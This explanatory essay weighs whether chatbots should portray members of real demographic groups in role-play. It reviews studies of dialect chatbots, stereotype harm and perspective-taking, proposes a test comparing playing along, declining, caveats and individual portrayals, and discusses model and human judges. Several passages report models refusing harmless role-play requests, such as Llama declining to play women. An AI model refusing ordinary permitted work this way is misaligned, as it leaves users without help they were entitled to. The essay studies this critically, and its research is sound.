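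People also encounter portrayals of their own group. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who speak African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who use queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was. A chatbot suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. GPT-4 had written the phrases in these varieties in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four out of five raters recognised as the right variety.

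The researchers expected people to prefer a chatbot that talked like them. Among the Black participants, the opposite happened. They trusted the standard English chatbot more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. The researchers report these differences as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation

The values were small, at about 0.2 for trust, satisfaction and frustration, and 0.12 for accepting suggestions. Asking participants directly which chatbot they preferred produced a larger difference, 0.44. Users of queer slang had no overall preference. They found the slang-using chatbot more frustrating, but they also had a stronger sense that someone was there.

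Participants' reactions differed widely. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", while another complained that even people who use the slang don't use it constantly. A Black participant said the chatbot's African American English "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another disliked the idea of an AI talking this way, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. But the researchers tagged only 1.4% of the comments from Black participants as finding the chatbot disrespectful, compared with 5.3% of those from users of queer slang. Far more of the Black participants praised standard English for being clear or formal, which people would naturally want in a quiz.

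Nobody in the experiment had asked the chatbot to talk like them. A user who requests a Black character has invited some kind of voice, but may not want one suited to a quiz. The result is therefore more useful for deciding how an ordinary assistant should talk than whether it should accept a role. It does suggest that members of a group may dislike a portrayal even when other people have checked the language, so a developer can't assume that accurate dialect will make the portrayal acceptable to them.

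### What a portrayal does to its audience

A portrayal can hurt people without changing anyone's mind. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024), 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 9, how personally harmful they found machine errors. Women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype about 1.1 points higher than neutral errors. Among men, the difference was 0.2 and not statistically significant. The researchers found little immediate evidence of practical effects beyond how the errors felt. If reactions to role-play differ between groups in the same way, the average user's rating of a stereotyped character will understate how bad it is for the people it depicts.

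Fiction can also affect how people judge strangers. Thomas Ford (1997), in *Effects of Stereotypical Television Portrayals of African-Americans on Person Perception*, showed white participants comedy sketches with either stereotyped or neutral Black characters, then had them read about an assault. Those who had seen the stereotyped sketches were more inclined to think the suspect guilty if he was Black. This fits Murphy's finding, and it happened even though participants knew they were watching comedy. But the sketches were demeaning, so a milder stereotype, such as a generous man with too much lamb, should do less damage.

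Experiments with avatars have had conflicting results. In *The Influence of Racial Embodiment on Racial Bias in Immersive Virtual Environments* (2009), Victoria Groom, Jeremy Bailenson and Clifford Nass gave people a Black or a white body for a virtual job interview. Those with Black avatars showed more implicit bias in favour of white people afterwards. In *Putting Yourself in the Skin of a Black Avatar Reduces Implicit Racial Bias* (2013), Tabitha Peck and colleagues found that implicit bias fell when light-skinned women saw a dark-skinned virtual body move as their own. The job interview may have brought stereotypes about Black applicants to mind. If so, what happens in a scene could matter more than whose body or voice is in it.

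The same seems to be true of perspective-taking, one of the benefits people hope to get from role-play. Adam Galinsky and Gordon Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-Taking*, asked students to write about a day in the life of an elderly man in a photograph. Students told to see the day through his eyes wrote less stereotyped essays than students given no such instruction. But Jeanine Skorinko and Stacey Sinclair (2013), in *Perspective Taking Can Increase Stereotyping*, found that the exercise increased stereotyping when the person clearly fitted the stereotype. By that reasoning, imagining life as the man with fourteen guests could strengthen a user's stereotype, while imagining life as Karim, with his night shifts and his sofa, could weaken it.

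Role-play may also leave users too sure that they understand someone. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley report 25 experiments in which imagining another person's perspective didn't make people better at judging what that person thought or felt. Asking the person did make them more accurate. A chat with the simulated neighbour feels like asking him, because he answers, but the answers are the model's guesses. This is more worrying for a user who wants to learn what Middle Eastern men think than for one who is only rehearsing for the real conversation.

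### Whether declining is neutral

A company might decline such requests because it wants to avoid questions about race altogether. That works only if people see the chatbot and the characters it still plays as having no race.

In a 2026 study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz asked 459 Americans which racial or ethnic group they associated with six technologies, including AI, chatbots and self-driving cars (reported in Dolan, 2026, *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*). The sample had equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino people. On average, participants chose "White" for 72% of the technologies.

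Because a list of races invites people to pick one, another 465 people wrote their answers in an empty box instead. They named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were white. That makes about 53% of all answers white, which is lower than 72% but still a majority. The pattern held regardless of the participant's own race. But the empty box still came with a question about race, so the study can't show how often people think of a chatbot as white when nobody has raised the subject.

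The result fits the earlier finding that models' default persona leans white and Western, although a chatbot isn't the same as a character it plays. If a model plays only "a man," many users will probably picture him as white, so the model hasn't avoided questions about race.

The study doesn't show that playing more minority characters would fix this. Participants gave less intellectually demanding work to a system when they read that its training data came from Black and Latino adults. Users might also take a character's advice less seriously when his ethnicity is stated, however well the model plays him.

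### Weighing the two harms

The refusal rates above describe accidents. A model with a policy of declining would refuse every request to play a member of a real group, including the ones it would have handled well. Suppose p is the share of portrayals that are badly flawed, h is the average harm that a flawed one does, and r is the average harm of a refusal, including the loss of a role-play that might have gone well. Declining is the better policy only if:

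p × h > r

If half of a model's portrayals are badly flawed, refusing does less harm on average only if a flawed portrayal does more than twice as much harm as a refusal. If the model portrayed characters better, fewer portrayals would be badly flawed, and the case for refusing would be weaker.

The harms also fall on different people. A refusal harms the user, who is aware of it, and the harm may be greater when the user belongs to the group, like the comedian who couldn't get a monologue in her own voice. A flawed portrayal may please the user but harm someone outside the conversation, such as the next Middle Eastern man the user meets. Surveys of user satisfaction don't measure that harm. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people preferred full answers even when imagining a malicious motive, so relying on user ratings alone would always lead to playing the character.

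A refusal is usually easier to undo than a flawed portrayal, because the user can rephrase the request, try again or open another chatbot. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once to play 107 of the 627 women in Sharma and colleagues' study, but refused only 17 of them in all three runs. A user who picks up a false idea from a flawed portrayal has no reason to try again, because nothing appears to have gone wrong. The advantage of refusing would shrink if every major chatbot declined such requests however they were worded.

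Whether a refusal or a flawed portrayal does more harm depends heavily on the use. A refusal probably harms a novelist more than a bad character she can rewrite. A student nurse would be better off with no simulation than with a stereotyped 80-year-old patient, provided that her course has other ways to practise. In an ordinary chat about the weekend, both harms are small. Declining is hard to justify there unless many small distortions add up across millions of users, as they might if the model plays the same stereotyped man every time.

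The largest gap in the evidence is whether the effects of flawed portrayals add up over time. Ford, Murphy and the avatar researchers studied audiences for film, television and virtual reality, but none followed people through weeks of chatting with a stereotyped character. The studies that counted refusals used classification tasks, questionnaires and jokes, not open-ended conversations with the largest current models. None of these studies asked the people most affected whether they would prefer a flawed portrayal or a refusal. Basoah and colleagues asked Black and LGBTQ+ participants how they felt about a chatbot that used their language, but not how they would feel about one that refused to.

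## How to test the options against each other

The studies of refusals and the audits of caricature used different models, groups and prompts, so combining their results wouldn't show which of the four responses works best. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison, which would involve giving one model the same requests four times and telling it in turn to play the character as asked, decline, add a caveat, and play a particular individual. Most of the materials for this test already exist, and the difficult part is deciding what counts as a failure and who should judge it.

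### The requests

A useful set of requests would vary in:

- purpose (fiction, practice, teaching, research or a casual chat)
- group
- topic, from the weekend to the politics of the region
- amount of detail (a label, a name and a job, or a full paragraph)
- length (one reply or a scene of twenty)

Five purposes, twelve groups, four topics, three amounts of detail and two lengths give 5 × 12 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 requests, or 5,760 conversations across the four policies. Generating them is cheap. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) paid about $60 for 16 models' answers to 2,360 prompts in *SpecEval*. Long scenes would cost more, and paying people to read them would cost far more still.

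The groups should include white men, Christians and "a person" with no group specified, or the test can't show whether a policy treats some groups differently. In the long scenes, the user's lines should follow a script. One line should make the character's background relevant, for example by asking the neighbour why he needed such a big sofa. Another should invite him to speak for his group.

Testing in English alone isn't enough. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages. About half of the harmful stereotypes a model produced appeared in only one or two of the languages.

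The set also needs hostile requests, because otherwise a model that plays anyone for any purpose would get a perfect score for never refusing. The set could follow *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts 250 harmless prompts with 200 unsafe ones. Some of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. For role-play, a harmless request might ask the model to play a Middle Eastern neighbour who is furious about the user's hedge. The matching hostile request would ask for a neighbour whose behaviour proves that Middle Eastern men are all violent.

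Some requests fall in between, such as a comedy waiter with a hammy accent. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the model judging whether answers followed OpenAI's rules could label an answer "ambiguous" when the rules were unclear. A role-play test could use the same label and report those requests separately.

The wording of each policy matters too. When Le Jeune and colleagues added a sentence to their story prompts asking for "a focus on fairness and objectivity", the number of harmful stereotypes stayed at 94. It fell to 81 when they instead told the models not to rely on stereotypes, though a drop that small could be due to chance. A developer who tests only one wording per policy might compare a well-worded version of one policy with a badly worded version of another.

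### What to measure

The main measure for declining is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The developer should report this share for each group, since a low average can hide that the model refuses most requests to play members of one group. Testers should also check whether the refusals offer a useful alternative.

Researchers can test a caveat by measuring what people believe afterwards. One group would read a role-play with a caveat, a second the same role-play without it, and a third an unrelated conversation. Everyone would then estimate how many Middle Eastern men out of 100 spent last Saturday at a large family meal. Suppose the average answers are 39 with the caveat, 42 without it and 30 after the unrelated conversation. The role-play alone raised the estimate by 12, and the caveat reduced that increase by 3, or a quarter. Asking again a week later would show whether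 either effect lasts.

Both ways of playing along need measures of caricature, variety and faithfulness to the request. Marked words and the exaggeration score can cover part of the first. For variety, the developer could send the same request 50 times and count the neighbours' jobs with a formula that Le Jeune and colleagues use to measure how widely a stereotype spreads across languages:

effective number = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

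Here pᵢ is the share of neighbours with job i. If 25 are radiographers and 25 are teachers, the effective number of jobs is 2. If 40 are radiographers and 10 are teachers, it is about 1.6, because most of the neighbours have the same job.

Faithfulness means the character has everything the user specified. A "Middle Eastern man" with no connection to the Middle East fails. Judges should read the whole scene, because a first reply about a sofa may not show whether a character named Karim has that connection. This measure also catches a model that lowers its caricature scores by playing its default persona under the name Karim.

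### When groups should differ

Many fairness tests treat any difference between groups as a fault. That is wrong for a survey simulation, which should reproduce the differences between real people. One can measure the error as:

excess difference = difference between simulated groups − difference between real groups

Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men support some policy, a real difference of 20 points. A model whose simulated women and men support it at 62% and 44% has an excess of −2, which is very good. A model whose simulated women and men both support it at 50% has an excess of −20, because it erases a real disagreement. A score that rewards the smallest difference between the groups would rank the second model first.

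In a chat about the weekend, the persona's demographic group should usually make almost no difference to the replies. A Middle Eastern man is as likely as anyone else to have trouble moving a sofa and to be annoyed about it. There are exceptions, such as a neighbour who is fasting for Ramadan. The people designing the test should therefore write down which differences each request warrants before they see any replies.

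Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built 16,000 questions for *Fairness through Difference Awareness* to test whether models treat groups differently when they should. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this.

A portrayal can reflect a real difference between groups and still be harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues asked raters separately whether each pattern was common in real life and whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. People on low incomes do have less education on average, but the raters still thought it harmful for stories to keep casting them as less educated. They didn't object to stories that showed pensioners as retired. In a survey simulation, though, leaving out the link between income and education would be a mistake.

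The neighbour raises the same problem. The strength of a link in *StereoTales* is its "lift":

lift = P(immigrant | Middle Eastern) / P(immigrant)

A lift of 1 would mean that Middle Eastern characters were immigrants as often as characters in general. The lift was about 1.4, and the link appeared in all ten languages. Most people from the Middle East who live in Europe or America are immigrants, so a survey of residents there should show a lift above 1. But a man talking about his weekend doesn't need an immigration history, and the user in the neighbour example never said where he was born.

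### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests the four policies on 100 requests, 90 harmless and 10 hostile. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the model refuses the ten hostile requests under every policy. "Unmet" counts the harmless requests that the model refused or answered with a character that didn't suit the user. "Stereotyped" counts the characters that judges found stereotyped. The judges found 40 under both the caveat policy and the policy of playing the character as asked, but the table lists 30 for the caveat policy because the caveat undoes a quarter of those characters' effect on readers.

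The cost of a policy is:

cost = (weight of an unmet request × unmet) + (weight of a stereotype × stereotyped)

| Policy | Unmet | Stereotyped | Cost with equal weights | Cost if an unmet request counts 4 times | Cost if a stereotype counts 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play as asked | 5 | 40 | 45 | 60 | 405 |
| Decline | 90 | 0 | 90 | 360 | 90 |
| Add a caveat | 10 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 310 |
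| Play an individual | 20 | 12 | 32 | 92 | 140 |

When an unmet request and a stereotype count equally, playing an individual ranks first. If an unmet request counts four times as much as a stereotype, playing the character as asked ranks first and playing an individual drops to third. Declining ranks first once a stereotype counts more than about 5.8 times as much as an unmet request.

The caveat ranks first only when a stereotype counts between 0.50 and 0.56 times as much as an unmet request. If the caveat had no effect on beliefs, it would do worse than playing the character as asked, however much a stereotype counts, because it would annoy a few more users and leave just as many stereotypes. Warning labels on chatbots have had weak results, so it is a real possibility that the caveat has no effect.

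A single table for all purposes would also hide many differences between them. For example, stereotypes should carry less weight for a novelist than for a student nurse. Users and the people portrayed may disagree about the weights too. A developer could publish how each option scores for each purpose under a range of weights, so that readers could see which weights led to the developer's policy.

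### Models as judges

Developers will have thousands of conversations to read, so they will want a model to judge them. *StereoTales* is a good test of how far they can trust a model's judgments.

Each story prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as confronting a neighbour. Three smaller models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits, such as age, education and job. Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 associations between traits that appeared together far more often than chance would predict. The prompts asked for plenty of detail about the character's background, so the stories probably contain more of it than a conversation between neighbours would.

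Then 247 people in Britain each rated 50 associations from 1 to 5 for harm. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models disproportionately gave nonbinary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 linked being Jewish with working in finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

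The same 23 models also rated the associations. Their average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62, but they rated stereotypes involving religion, immigration, age, education or income as less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as more harmful. These gaps were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but they appeared across companies, so replacing one company's judge with another's wouldn't remove them. A model judging the neighbour would probably be a little too lenient about stereotypes of his religion.

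Models and people agreed on whether an association was harmful or benign in 77% of cases. A judge that called every association benign would have agreed with people more often, about 85% of the time, because people rated only about 15% of the associations harmful.

Every model also produced associations that it rated as harmful, which suggests that a model could catch some of its own stereotypes by rereading a reply before sending it. But it would miss many of the most common ones, because education, employment and income were among the traits that produced the most harmful associations, and the models underrated the harm of associations with those traits.

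The human ratings also have limits. The raters saw only a one-line summary of each association, not the stories, and 89.9% of them were white and 3.2% Asian. With about eight ratings per association, roughly three out of four associations would have had no Asian rater, assuming random assignment. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose a uniform panel because they thought raters from different cultures would disagree so much that the results would be hard to read. But developers need to know about that disagreement when they test role-play.

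### Members of the group as judges

People who belong to a group can notice things that outsiders miss. *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports on 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability and marked up its answers. The participants seldom called an answer offensive, so a judge looking for insults would have passed most of the answers. But they objected to subtler patterns that they knew from films and their own lives, such as portraying disabled people as existing to inspire everyone else.

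Members of the group can also decide what the test looks for. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2023) based its test on a survey of LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes they face. In the neighbour example, Middle Eastern men could list the clichés before anyone scores a conversation. Their list might well leave out the lamb and include something that no outsider had thought of.

Members disagree with one another, though. In a 2016 Washington Post poll, nine in ten Native Americans said the name of the Washington Redskins football team didn't bother them. *Unpacking the Mascot Debate* (Fryberg, Eason and colleagues, 2021) reported a survey of more than 1,000 Native Americans in which about half thought the name offensive. Opposition was stronger among people who identified more strongly as Native American. The two surveys asked different questions and recruited people in different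 ways, so a developer could get either answer by choosing whom to ask and how.

A rater's demographic group is also a weak guide to how that person will judge a text. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tried to predict how individual people would rate toxic comments. Adding the raters' demographics didn't significantly improve the predictions. A developer who hires one Middle Eastern rater and assumes he speaks for all Middle Eastern people makes the same mistake as a user who treats the simulated neighbour as a spokesman.

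A better plan is to recruit perhaps twenty raters from each group, with different ages, religions and backgrounds, and to publish the spread of their ratings. If ten raters give a portrayal 1 for harm and ten give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all twenty had given it 3. A median can also hide disagreement when a panel includes people from outside the group. If two of eight raters belong to the group and both choose 5 while the other six choose 2, the median is 2, so the portrayal passes.

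Members of the group are well placed to judge whether a portrayal is insulting or rings false, but the user should judge whether it helped with the novel or the practice session.

### Checking a model against its maker's rules

*SpecEval* is a narrower test of whether models follow the rules their makers have published. One model invents situations that would test a rule and writes prompts for them. A second model answers, and a third scores the answers from 1 to 5. Over three rounds, the first model uses the scores to search for harder prompts. Ahmed and colleagues kept 20 prompts per rule and had a judge decide whether each model's answers complied.

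In their main comparison, each company's model answered the prompts and also judged the answers, since a model should at least meet its own maker's standards. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Those models are now out of date. In OpenAI's tests from March 2026, Guo and Wolfe report 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

A judge can follow the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. One OpenAI rule required models to prevent imminent harm but keep their advice generic. When a user asked how to resuscitate a friend lying unconscious beside a pool, three models explained CPR, and every judge ruled that their answers broke the rule. Under a rule against stereotypes, a judge could fail a portrayal of Karim because he grills lamb with his mother, but pass one of a neighbour with no background at all. Guo and Wolfe reduce this risk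 by giving the judge a short note on what compliance means for each prompt. They check the notes against sample answers that people have labelled.

People don't find such judgements easy either. Ahmed and colleagues had three people rate 60 answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The three pairs of raters had kappa scores of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers attribute the low scores to most answers having complied. If two raters each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so even 84% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11. A role-play test would give clearer results if it included plenty of bad portrayals as well as good ones.

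The 46 OpenAI rules in *SpecEval* include ones on hateful content and assuming good intentions, but not the one on accents. A developer could add that rule and any on role-play, then generate 20 prompts for each demographic group. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* is a closer fit for testing long scenes. It splits Anthropic's rules into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, then pressures models over several turns.

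None of these tests can show which of the four policies is best, because they measure how well a model follows its policy. If a company's rule was to refuse every request to play a member of a real group, its model would get full marks for refusing all 90 harmless requests in the worked example. The tests become useful once a company has chosen a policy and written it in enough detail to check. If the policy gives only a broad value, such as care in OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, a judge would have to decide whether details such as fourteen guests and a grilled lamb show enough care.
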